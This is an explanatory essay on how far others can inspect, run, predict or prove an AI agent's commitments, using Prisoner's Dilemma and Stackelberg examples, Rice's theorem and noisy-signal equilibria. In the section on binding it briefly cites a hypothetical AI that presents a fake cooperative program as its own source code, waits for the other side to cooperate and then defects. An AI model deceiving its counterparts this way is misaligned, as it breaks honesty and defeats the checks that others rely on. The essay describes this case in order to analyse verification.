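# Degrees of legibility for an artificial agent's commitments

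## What it means to see an agent's commitment

A commitment is a fixed rule for future action that an agent will follow even when breaking it would benefit the agent. People make their commitments believable with contracts, deposits and reputations. An artificial agent, meaning a program that chooses actions on someone's behalf, has another way to do this. Its behaviour follows from its code, which other parties may be able to inspect before they deal with it. Writers call such agents transparent, open-source, simulatable or verifiable, but these words refer to quite different kinds of access. Someone can have a program's full code and still be unable to predict what it will do. How much access a person needs before relying on an agent's promise depends on what the promise is for, and working that out takes a little game theory.

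### One game, used throughout

A game, in this sense, consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every combination of actions, which is a number measuring how much a player values the result. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried out on two colleagues in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) includes a version about caps. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must either hand over a cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect). Suppose each values the cap in hand at 1 and the other's cap at 3. Counting gains and losses from where they start, with Rose's payoff first, the game is:

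| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rose cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Rose defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given behaviour by the others. If Bill hands over his cap, Rose gets 3 by keeping hers and 2 by giving it. If Bill keeps his, she gets 0 by keeping hers and −1 by giving it. Keeping the cap, or defecting, is better by 1 either way, and the same holds for Bill. So both defect and get 0, although an exchange would have given them 2 each.

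A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Mutual defection is the only one here. The economist Roger Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling’s Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason for caring about equilibria: if everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, and the prediction would undo itself. (Many games have several equilibria, and then the argument does not pick one.)

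Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, and the draw is the action it produces on one occasion. If Rose cooperates with probability *p* and Bill independently with probability *q*, her expected payoff is 3*q* − *p*, because she gains 3 with probability *q* and gives up 1 with probability *p*. Whatever *q* is, she does best with *p* = 0, so neither cap owner gains by randomising. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a player whose move the opponent can foresee loses, and in equilibrium both players choose each action with probability 1/3. John Nash proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

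### Why a player might give up a choice

Losing an option can help a bargainer. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained how with a house sale. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, so he would walk away from it, and a seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept. According to Myerson, the later Nobel laureates John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten credited Schelling with being the first to point out how important the ability to make firm commitments is.

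Economists study the one-sided case as a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market where one firm moves before the others. The player who commits is the leader and the one who replies is the follower. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses this example, with the leader choosing the row and her payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
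| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. Without commitment, the follower therefore expects Up and plays Left, and each gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower's best response becomes Right, so the leader gets 2 despite giving up her better action.

Merely announcing Down does not change the outcome. As Conitzer points out, the leader would still gain 1 by switching to Up afterwards, so the follower expects the switch and plays Left anyway. Commitment works in this model only if the leader cannot backtrack and the follower sees the commitment before moving.

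Both requirements are hard to meet in practice. Schelling's buyer is safe only while the seller cannot reach the third party and pay a modest sum to have the bet cancelled. The background paper to the 2005 economics prize, *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), treats this as a matter of degree, since commitments that are easy to reverse will not win large concessions. Visibility can fail too. Schelling imagines two bargainers who send binding offers by letter. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they may lock themselves into incompatible positions and lose the sale, because each offer binds its sender before it can influence the recipient.

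In the cap game, a plain commitment to cooperate would hurt Bill, because Rose would keep her cap, take his, and leave him with −1. He needs a conditional commitment to hand over his cap if Rose hands over hers, and otherwise to keep it. If Rose moves first and Bill has not made this commitment, she keeps her cap because she knows that Bill prefers 3 to 2 and would keep both. If he has made it, she gets 2 by handing over her cap and 0 by keeping it, so she cooperates. Schelling analyses a game with this structure under the heading of promises. He finds that only one party needs to be able to commit if the other can move first, but both need this ability if they must move simultaneously.

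### The agent as a function

For an artificial agent all this can be stated more exactly. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, treat a program as deterministic in itself and supply the randomness from outside, as a sequence of random numbers. In simplified form:

action = run(code, input, seed)

An agent's code, input and random seed together determine its action. The code is everything that fixes the agent's behaviour in advance. For an agent built on a neural network, this includes the weights, which are the numbers set by training. The input is whatever reaches the agent at the time, such as messages, the other player's move, or perhaps the other player's own code. The seed stands for the random numbers the agent uses. If the code and input are fixed but the seed varies, the agent plays a mixed strategy.

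Suppose a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates whenever the number is below 0.9. Its mixed strategy is to cooperate nine times in ten, but it defects on an occasion when the number is 0.95. An observer can know the strategy without knowing what the program will do on that occasion. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) show in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that it matters a good deal which of the two the observer learns.

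A commitment is now a property of the code. If a program makes Bill's conditional promise for him, the promise means that run returns "cooperate" for every input in which Rose has handed over her cap, whatever the seed. The temptation to back out, which undid the leader's bare announcement, matters only if the code responds to it.

### Four grades of access

An observer can stand in several relations to that function. The four below differ in what they let the observer compute.

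| Grade | What the observer has | What the observer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | The agent's code or weights, as text or numbers | Facts about the text itself, such as its length or whether it matches another text |
| Execution | The ability to run the agent on inputs of the observer's choice | The agent's action on each input tried |
| Prediction | Knowledge, before the real interaction, of what the agent will do or with what probabilities | A best response to the agent |
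| Proof | The ability to establish a statement about the agent for every input in a stated class | Whether a promise holds across the class, including on inputs nobody has tried |

The order is not a ladder, and an observer can have a later grade while lacking an earlier one.

An observer can run an agent without seeing its code if a company allows outsiders to query it on the company's servers. If the observer can set the random seed, a run shows exactly what the agent does with that seed. Otherwise, each run is a sample, and the observer has to estimate the probabilities of the agent's actions from repeated runs.

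The definition of prediction leaves open how the observer gets the knowledge. Kovařík and colleagues mention reading the source code and reasoning about it, or running a copy in a simulated environment, and assume that either takes effort. A long record of past behaviour might also serve. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* defines an agent's ability to commit as the ability to bring others to hold a model of its future behaviour that matches its own. This is close to prediction, and it does not mention code. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) begin instead from possession, with agents and institutions that can view each other's internal programming, as when one company reads another's bylaws. Leskelä also warns that being able to interpret an agent's decisions does not seem to make them simulatable or otherwise verifiable in a particular bargaining situation, which is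 a good reason to keep the terms separate.

Unlike the other kinds of evidence, a proof covers a whole class of inputs at once. A thousand runs in which the agent cooperated can't establish with certainty what it will do on the next input. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes an agent arranging a trip under a contract to spend at most 2,000, disclose data only to the consulate, and book no hotel rated below 7. The agent has to attach a proof of compliance to every call it makes to the outside world, and a small checker blocks the call if the proof is wrong. Finding a proof may be hard, but checking one is easy, so the observer can leave the finding to the agent without having to trust it. The observer can then rely on the agent and the checker together to let through no call that breaches the contract, even without understanding the agent's code.

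### Binding

Suppose Rose has all four grades: she has the text of Bill's program, has run it, knows what it will do against her, and has a proof that it always cooperates with cooperators. She can still end up with −1, even if everything she knows about the program is true, because a different program may make Bill's move. In the online discussion *Proof of Collusion*, a participant called Nisan describes an AI that writes a program that cooperates if and only if the other side does, presents it as its own source code, waits for the other side to cooperate, and then defects.

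Binding is the assurance that the agent inspected is the one that will act, unchanged. None of the four grades provides it, because each gives knowledge about a particular piece of code, not about which code a machine will be running at a given moment. This is true even of prediction. The observer's forecast is about the agent it studied, and somebody could substitute a different one before play begins.

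For a deployed agent, "unchanged" has to cover more than the model. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, compares three things with their approved versions just before the agent runs: the model, the tools it can call, and the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Any mismatch stops the run. All three belong to the "code" in the function above, because changing any of them can change the action. The design does not repeat the check for agents that a request reaches later, in another office or organisation. If the first agent delegated a promise, someone relying on that promise would therefore have binding for the agent they dealt with but not for the agent that acts.

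The two requirements of the Stackelberg model apply here as legibility and binding. The four grades of legibility concern whether others can see the commitment, and binding concerns whether anyone can replace it. Either can fail without the other. If everyone knows that a particular sealed device will act, but nobody knows its contents, the commitment is binding but not legible. A program that stays unchanged until it acts can also let its partner down if the partner missed an exception in its text. Schelling pointed out that any loophole the threatened party can see weakens a threat, but in a promise the dangerous loophole is one that the relying party cannot see.

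### The least an observer must be shown

The practical question is what an observer must be shown, at a minimum, for a given use of a commitment. An observer who sees too little may rely on a promise that doesn't hold. But asking to see more requires more analysis, and an owner may refuse to hand over valuable code. Kovařík and colleagues also identify games in which cooperation depends on the inspected agent keeping some privacy.

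What it means to see an agent's commitment may differ between uses of commitment, and four need examining. In the first, only the leader commits and a follower responds, as in Conitzer's example. In the second, agents that move at the same time make conditional commitments. Neither can wait to see what the other does, so each must make its action depend on something else about the other, such as its code. The third is the argument from translucency, which holds that an agent may do well to be cooperative if others can detect its disposition with some probability short of certainty. In the fourth, a mediator, which can be a party or a device, follows a rule fixed in advance to send players recommendations or act for them. Players have reason to follow the recommendations when the rule produces a correlated equilibrium, which is a distribution over joint actions such that each player, told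 only its own part, does best to follow it.

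## How having, running, predicting and proving come apart

The four grades of access form a partial order, meaning that some pairs can't be ranked, so someone asking an owner for access can't simply choose a point on a single scale. Within one grade, the ranking is clear, since an observer who can run an agent on a thousand inputs learns at least as much as one who can run it on only ten of them. Ranking one grade above another nearly always requires an added assumption.

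### Holding the file and running it

Suppose Bill's agent in the cap game is the following program, and Rose has its full text:

*If Rose has handed over her cap and the instructions file contains the word "fair", hand over Bill's cap. Otherwise keep it.*

Rose can read this whole program and still be unable to run it as Bill will, because she lacks the instructions file. The program makes Bill's conditional promise if the file contains "fair" and always defects otherwise. The file counts as part of the agent's code, so Rose has only part of that code. This gap is easy to overlook with a language model, because the weights are enormous and the system prompt may fill a single page. Tools can leave the same gap. If an agent consults a private price database before it decides, an observer without the database cannot reproduce its decisions.

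Sometimes the observer has everything needed to run a model except a suitable machine. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes. Someone with an ordinary laptop and a large disk could compare that file with another copy, but could not run the model at any useful speed.

Customers who query a company's hosted model are normally in the reverse position, able to run the model without having it. Running an agent on some inputs can leave its behavior on others unknown. Suppose a deterministic agent can receive only ten different messages, and an observer has tried seven of them and seen it cooperate each time. The agent could either cooperate or not on each of the other three, so 2³ = 8 different rules fit the evidence, and only one of them cooperates on all ten messages.

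*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) represents such partial access in general as a map from the program the other player submitted to a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the programs it might have submitted. With full access, the belief assigns probability 1 to the true program. With no access, the belief is the same whatever the true program is. Query access falls in between, because the belief is the same for any two programs that give the same answers to every query tried.

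The problem gets much worse with more possible inputs. Suppose an agent cooperates unless the message contains one particular 20-digit number. There are about 10²⁰ candidates, so a million random queries have roughly one chance in 10¹⁴ of finding the exception, whereas someone reading the program's text might notice it in a minute. The text is more informative here, but a few runs of the complete agent would have been more informative in the example of the instructions file, so neither possession nor execution ranks above the other.

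### Running an agent without foreseeing it

Even with unlimited runs, an observer may be unable to predict what an agent will do, for example because the agent uses a private random seed. Suppose an observer runs a copy of the program that cooperates nine times in ten. In 100 runs with fresh random numbers, the observer will see about 90 cooperations, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03 on the estimated probability. Ten thousand runs reduce the error to 0.003. But if the real agent later draws its random number from a source the observer cannot see, no number of runs will reveal that number.

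An observer may also not know what input the agent will actually receive. Suppose an agent buys at any price up to 80, and an observer has run it at every whole price from 1 to 200. The observer now knows what the agent will do at each of those prices. But predicting whether it will buy tomorrow also requires knowing tomorrow's price, which the observer can't learn from any amount of access to the agent.

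Finally, running a copy of an agent may take too long to predict its reply. If the agent computes for an hour before answering an offer, an observer who receives the offer at the same moment and runs the copy on an equally fast machine gets the result just as the agent replies. To predict the reply, the observer needs a faster machine, a shortcut through the computation, or the offer in advance.

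Having an agent's source code does not always help predict what it will do. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study programs only a few lines long that read each other's full code and try to prove things about each other before acting. Some pairs that look bound to defect turn out to cooperate. Critch and colleagues argue that without new theorems the designers could not foresee even a single outcome, despite having all the code.

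### Knowing the probabilities and knowing the draw

Predicting an agent can mean knowing the probability of each action it might take, or knowing which action it will take. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors for him, and the robot picks each of the three actions with probability 1/3. Knowing these probabilities doesn't help Alice, because every reply does equally well against them. She can win every round if she knows which action the robot will play.

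Other robots fall between these extremes. One might play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Alice's best reply is paper, which beats rock with probability 1/2, ties with paper with probability 1/4 and loses to scissors with probability 1/4. If a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, she averages 1/4. The table compares the average scores she can secure against three robots.

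| Robot's rule | Alice knows neither | Alice knows the probabilities | Alice knows the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action with probability 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rock 1/2, paper 1/4, scissors 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Always rock | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only when the rule is deterministic do the two kinds of knowledge coincide.

The timing of the randomising also matters. In a variation that Kovařík and colleagues describe, Bob owns three robots, each able to play only one action, and picks one at random before Alice inspects it. Over many games the odds are the same as with the single randomising robot. But because Bob makes the draw before Alice looks, learning the robot's strategy tells her the exact action. An observer who receives an agent's probabilities should therefore ask whether the agent still has a draw to make.

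Knowing the draw is more useful than knowing the probabilities for winning a single round. But an observer who knows only that the robot will play rock this time can't tell whether it always plays rock or does so one time in three, and someone deciding whether to admit the robot to a thousand games needs to know that. For the same reason, a randomised promise is hard to check afterwards. If Bill's agent promised to cooperate with probability 0.9 and then defected, it may still have kept its promise. Which kind of knowledge helps the two players more depends on the game, as the analysis of one-sided commitments will show.

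### Forecasts from a record or a resemblance

An observer can sometimes predict an agent that she can neither read nor run. Suppose the agent has kept all of its last 300 agreements. If it broke one agreement in a hundred at random, it would keep 300 in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The record is therefore fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, provided that the next agreement resembles the earlier ones. A program that honours every agreement worth less than 10,000 and breaks the first larger one would have the same record if all 300 agreements were worth less than that.

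Resemblance between agents also makes prediction possible. If Rose's agent and Bill's are copies of one deterministic program and receive the same input, they will act alike, and Rose can know this without reading the program. But she will not know what Bill's agent will do until she knows what her own will do.

The similarity between agents is usually weaker. Duclaux and colleagues mention agents that know little more than that they come from the same model family or company. They also cite earlier work by Oesterheld and colleagues, in which each program receives a single number measuring how similar the two programs are. How well such a number predicts behavior depends on what it measures. For example, two agents with identical weights but opposite system prompts are nearly the same file, yet they may behave in opposite ways.

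### Three programs that pass every test

An observer may predict an agent correctly on every input anyone has tried and still have no proof about the rest. For example, suppose three programs could act for Bill. Each receives Rose's cap and a whole number *n* of at least 10,000, and gives Bill's cap in return except in one case. Two of them use the logarithmic integral, li(*n*), a standard estimate of the number of primes up to *n*.

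| Program | Keeps both caps if | Does such an *n* exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Goldbach | *n* is even and is not the sum of two primes | Unknown |
| Overcount | there are more primes up to *n* than li(*n*) | Yes |
| Margin | the number of primes up to *n* differs from li(*n*) by more than √*n* · ln(*n*) / 8π | No |

When *n* = 1,000,000, the Goldbach program cooperates because *n* is the sum of the primes 17 and 999,983. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and li(1,000,000) is about 130 higher, so Overcount cooperates too. Margin also cooperates, because the permitted difference is about 550. All three cooperate on every *n* up to 4 × 10¹⁸, the limit to which computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture, so nobody could tell them apart by testing them in that range.

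They are nevertheless very different partners. Overcount is certain to defect somewhere. The estimate exceeds the true count for every *n* tested up to 10¹⁹, but mathematicians have proved that the order reverses near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. A fact-checking page, plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, credits the two findings to papers by Jan Büthe and by Kuok Fai Chao and Roger Plymen. (No existing computer could count the primes up to a number that large, so in practice Overcount would stall before it defected. An exception triggered by a 20-digit number has no such handicap.)

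Margin never defects, but nobody could be sure of that until recently. Its safety follows from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how closely the primes follow their expected frequency. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's AI system Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that it had passed the checks of Lean's own organisations by the next day. Margin's code and test record did not change that week, but an observer who had previously relied on tests alone now had a proof. She did not need to understand it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on the day of the announcement that mathematicians would probably accept a successful check before anyone fully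 understood the argument.

The Goldbach program is still in the position Margin was in before. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture* (Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh, 2026) offers a proof, but notes that the problem is officially open and that many earlier attempts remain unverified. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, posted 4 December 2026) still treats the statement as a conjecture.

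Sometimes an observer can prove only part of the promise she wants. Li and Liu (2026), in *Fourth moments of prime exponential sums and exceptional sets*, prove that at most roughly the square root of *N* even numbers up to *N* violate Goldbach's conjecture, if any do. Their proof assumes a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which has now been proved as well. An observer can thus establish that the Goldbach program defects on at most a vanishing share of large inputs. That may be enough for her if *n* is random, but an opponent who chooses *n* could ruin her with a single exception.

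### A proof that leaves the action open

A proof about an agent may also leave its next action unknown. An escrow program holds a buyer's money until the goods arrive. Suppose it pays the seller by this rule:

payment = min(invoice, 100) if the goods have arrived, and 0 otherwise

The buyer wants to know that the program will never pay more than 100. If the goods have arrived, the program pays the smaller of the invoice and 100. If they have not, it pays 0. The payment therefore cannot exceed 100, whatever the invoice. But the buyer cannot predict where between 0 and 100 the payment will fall, because she doesn't know what the invoice will be or whether the goods will arrive.

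A proof that the program never pays more than 100 is enough for the buyer's budget. The seller has to decide whether to ship, and he learns almost nothing from that proof, because a program that never pays anyone also never pays more than 100. He needs a proof that if the goods arrive and the invoice is at most 100, the payment equals the invoice. This also follows from the rule, but the buyer's proof does not include it.

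The value of a proof depends on the exact statement proved, and computers check only the statement they are given. Karazoupis demonstrates the danger with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean, where subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. His version uses such a subtraction instead of requiring that two primes add up exactly to the target, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even target from 6 upwards, including 20. Six checking programs correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true. Karazoupis also tested the pair with exact arithmetic on 999,998 targets and found that it gave the wrong sum for all but one.

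The escrow seller could make the same mistake. In this arithmetic, 0 − 60 equals 0, so a proof that "payment minus invoice equals 0" is valid for a program that pays nothing on an invoice of 60. Anyone who relies on a proof must therefore read the statement it proves, even if a computer checks the rest. Yates notes that, for the Riemann hypothesis, the checks also confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly.

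### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that there is no universal checker, a program that could take any agent's code and correctly answer whether the agent keeps a given promise. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) states informally that no program can work out from source code alone whether a procedure has a given non-trivial property of functions.

A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program returns for each input, as "returns 0 on every input" does. "Is less than a page long" is not semantic, because it depends on how the program is written. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. By Rice's theorem, for any non-trivial semantic property, no program can take the code of an arbitrary program and always answer correctly, yes or no, whether it has the property. *On the Semantics of Intensionality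 and Intensional Recursion* (2017) gives the formal version. All programs are numbered, and φₑ is the function that program number *e* computes, which may be undefined on inputs where the program never finishes. If *F* is a non-trivial set of such functions, no program decides, for every *e*, whether φₑ belongs to *F*. The theorem applies to Bill's conditional promise because the promise concerns only what his program returns.

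The usual proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. This can be hard even for a tiny program. One such program starts from a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. From 6 it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2, then stops at 1. The Collatz conjecture is that the program stops from every starting number. Angeltveit (2026), in *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture*, cites a computer check of every starting number below 2⁷¹ and writes that a proof appears to be out of reach with current techniques.

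Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single program solves the halting problem in general. If one did, someone could use it to write a second program that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when given its own text. The second program then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, the second program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible.

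Now suppose somebody has a universal checker for Bill's promise. Take any program *M* and any input *x*, and write a new agent, *T*, as follows:

*Whatever the input, first run M on x and ignore the result. Then cooperate.*

If *M* stops on *x*, then *T* always gets to its last step and cooperates, so it keeps the promise. If *M* never stops on *x*, then *T* never returns anything, and so breaks the promise. The checker's verdict on *T* therefore reveals whether *M* stops on *x*. Since *M* and *x* could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. For another property, replace the final step with the behaviour of some program that has the property. (If a program that never returns anything already has the property, use one that lacks it, and read the verdict the other way round.)

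The same trouble arises without the artificial, self-referring programs of Turing's argument, as Brossard (2026) shows in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, with a proof checked by computer. He attaches a pair of programs to each polynomial equation, such as *x*² − 2*y*² = 1. Both search for a whole-number solution. If they find one, the first then behaves like a program that has the property in question, and the second like one that lacks it. If no solution exists, both search forever and behave identically. A universal checker would therefore give the two programs different verdicts exactly when the equation has a solution, but an earlier theorem shows that no program can decide this for all polynomial equations.

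### What the theorem leaves possible

Rice's theorem rules out any single procedure that gives a correct answer for every program. *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) therefore presents it as a limit on *uniform* certification. An observer about to deal with one particular agent does not need a procedure that works for every program, and the theorem does not invalidate the proof that the escrow program never overpays.

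A checker can also be useful if it sometimes gives no verdict. It might search for a proof up to some length and report whether it found one. Critch and colleagues discuss a program that defects whatever it reads. A search limited to proofs of 10 characters misses this fact because the proof is longer than that. A search that allows a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, finds it. An observer should therefore not conclude from a failed search that the promise is false.

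The owner can help the observer by writing the agent to be easy to inspect, and Critch and colleagues mention programming languages designed for formal verification as one way to do this. Proofs are also possible for much harder programs than the escrow. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that search for proofs about each other, and every outcome they report is a theorem checked in Lean, although some of these theorems are conditional on an open question about proof length.

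Rice's theorem is also less of an obstacle with a deployed agent, because it depends on programs that may run forever. If an agent has a time limit and accepts only messages up to a fixed length, an observer could in principle settle any question about its behaviour by running it on every message with every seed. Duclaux and colleagues note that a successful simulation is a proof of what the program does in that case, so a complete set of runs would prove the whole promise. But there are far too many messages to try, since one of 125 characters, at eight bits each, can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰¹. The observer therefore needs an argument that covers many inputs at once, and whether anyone can find one depends on how the agent is built. Trained neural networks make this especially difficult.

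### Which grade yields which

The table gives the assumption an observer needs to move from each grade to another. It covers only the agent that was inspected, so the observer also needs binding to apply any of it to the agent that will act.

| Observer has | Observer wants | What must be added |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Execution | The rest of the code, including prompt and tools, and adequate hardware |
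| Possession | Prediction | Execution on the real input in time, or a program simple enough to reason through; for the draw, also the seed |
| Possession | Proof | An argument covering the whole class of inputs, which no general method is sure to find |
| Execution | Possession | The text itself, since programs with different texts can behave identically |
| Execution | Prediction of the probabilities | The real input in advance, and time for enough runs |
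| Execution | Prediction of the draw | The real input and the seed in advance, and time for one run |
| Execution | Proof | A finite class of inputs and seeds, and a run on every one |
| Prediction | Possession or execution | The code itself, or a way to query the agent |
| Prediction | Proof | Certainty in the forecast, for every input in the class |
| Proof | Possession or execution | The code itself, or a way to query the agent |
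| Proof | Prediction | A statement that fixes the action, or its probabilities, for the input that will arrive |

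## What a follower must know about a one-sided commitment

When only the leader commits, the follower just has to respond well, and predicting the leader's behaviour is enough for that. The follower doesn't need the leader's code or a proof about inputs that will never arrive. The textbook Stackelberg model assumes the follower has a prediction that is free, complete and always correct. Real forecasts of an agent's behaviour cost money, contain errors, rest on limited samples and leave out part of what the agent does. Some of these defects do little harm to a commitment, but others can undo it even when they are tiny.

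### A signal that is occasionally wrong

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens to the first mover's advantage if the follower sees the leader's choice imperfectly. In his example, two firms each choose between two levels of output. S belongs to the Stackelberg outcome, in which one firm leads, and C to the Cournot outcome, in which the firms choose at the same time. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs, with the leader's first:

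| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets 1 more from C than from S whatever the follower does, and the follower does best by matching the leader. If they move at the same time, both play C and get 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees her move, the follower will match it, so the leader gets 5 from S and 4 from C. She therefore plays S, and the follower gets only 2.

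Suppose the follower sees a signal that shows the leader's true move 99 times in 100 and the other move once. The leader still cannot take her move back, so her commitment is perfectly binding but no longer perfectly legible.

The only equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning those without randomisation, is for both players to play C. If the leader were to play S for certain in equilibrium, the follower would be sure of S before looking at the signal, because his expectations are correct in equilibrium. If the signal showed C, he would assume an error and play S anyway. But then the leader could switch to C and get 6 instead of 5, so this is not an equilibrium. If the leader plays C for certain, the follower again ignores the signal and plays C, and the leader would get only 3 by switching to S.

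This argument does not depend on the figure of 99 and works just as well for one error in a billion. Bagwell concluded that "even a slight amount of noise" eliminates the first mover's advantage.

### The equilibrium that Bagwell set aside

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the result depends on leaving out mixed strategies. When the noise is small, the game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome.

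Suppose the follower sees a signal of the leader's move that is 99% accurate. If he believes that she played S with probability μ, his expected payoff is 2μ + 3(1 − μ) from S and μ + 4(1 − μ) from C. The two are equal at μ = 1/2, so he plays whichever move he thinks she is more likely to have played. Now suppose the leader plays S with probability 0.99. After a signal of S, the follower is almost certain that she played S, so he plays S too. After a signal of C, either she played S and the signal was wrong, which has probability 0.99 × 0.01, or she played C and the signal was right, which has probability 0.01 × 0.99. These are equally likely, so the follower is indifferent and willing to randomise.

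Let *q* be the probability that he plays S after a signal of C. The leader's expected payoffs are:

from S: 3 + 2(0.99 + 0.01*q*)

from C: 4 + 2(0.01 + 0.99*q*)

She is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which requires *q* = 0.96/1.96, or about 0.49. She then gets 4.99, almost the full 5.

In a second mixed equilibrium, the leader plays S only 1% of the time. The follower plays C after a signal of C, and S about 51% of the time after a signal of S. The leader gets 4.01, barely more than without any commitment. Because the game has three equilibria, predicting one of them requires a theoretical reason. Van Damme and Hurkens combine elements of two earlier theories of equilibrium selection to select the equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, find a similar result for games with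 more players. Except in games with specially chosen payoffs, at least one outcome of the noise-free game approximately survives when the noise is small.

The high-commitment equilibrium weakens gradually as the signal gets worse:

| Accuracy of the signal | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after a signal of C | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | always | never | 5 |
| 99% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
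| 90% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.88 |
| 75% | 75% | never | 4.5 |

Just below 75% it disappears, and only the Cournot outcome is left.

In this equilibrium the leader has to play C now and then, because otherwise the follower would learn nothing from a signal of C and would stop looking. More generally, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, find that the leader benefits from commitment whenever the follower benefits from looking. They think the follower nearly always does, since a real follower is never entirely sure of the leader's preferences or rationality.

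### Failing to look and misreading

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also study a follower who sometimes sees nothing but never sees anything false. Applied to Bagwell's payoffs, their approach gives a strikingly different result. Suppose the follower sees the leader's move with probability *p*, and the leader doesn't know whether he has seen it. If everyone expects S, she gets 5 by playing it. If she switches to C, she gets 4 when he sees the switch and 6 when he doesn't, because a follower who has seen nothing still plays S. The switch therefore pays 4*p* + 6(1 − *p*), which is less than 5 if *p* is above 1/2. Full commitment is then an equilibrium without any randomising. (In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's own example, the threshold is 3/4.)

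A follower who looks only 60% of the time, but never misreads, can sustain a commitment that a 99% accurate signal cannot sustain in pure strategies. This is because a follower who knows that his evidence may be wrong can dismiss a signal of C as an error, which he cannot do with a move he has certainly seen. The difference matters when choosing between kinds of access to an artificial agent. Running a deterministic agent on the real input gives evidence that nobody can dismiss, as long as binding holds, whereas a forecast from past behaviour can still be wrong even if it is usually right.

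### What people do, and what evolution selects

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Their game had the same structure as his, and its Stackelberg outcome paid the leader 4.80 marks and its Cournot outcome 3.20. They ran three sessions of 40 students each, with signals that were 100%, 99% and 90% accurate. Students kept the same role for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. In the noisy sessions, each leader wrote her move on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the signal written on the outside would be true. The follower chose his move before opening the envelope. Huck and Müller later ran a ten-round session at 90% accuracy with 22 students.

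| Session | Leaders playing S in the first round | Leaders playing S in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% accurate | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% accurate | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% accurate, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90% accurate, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

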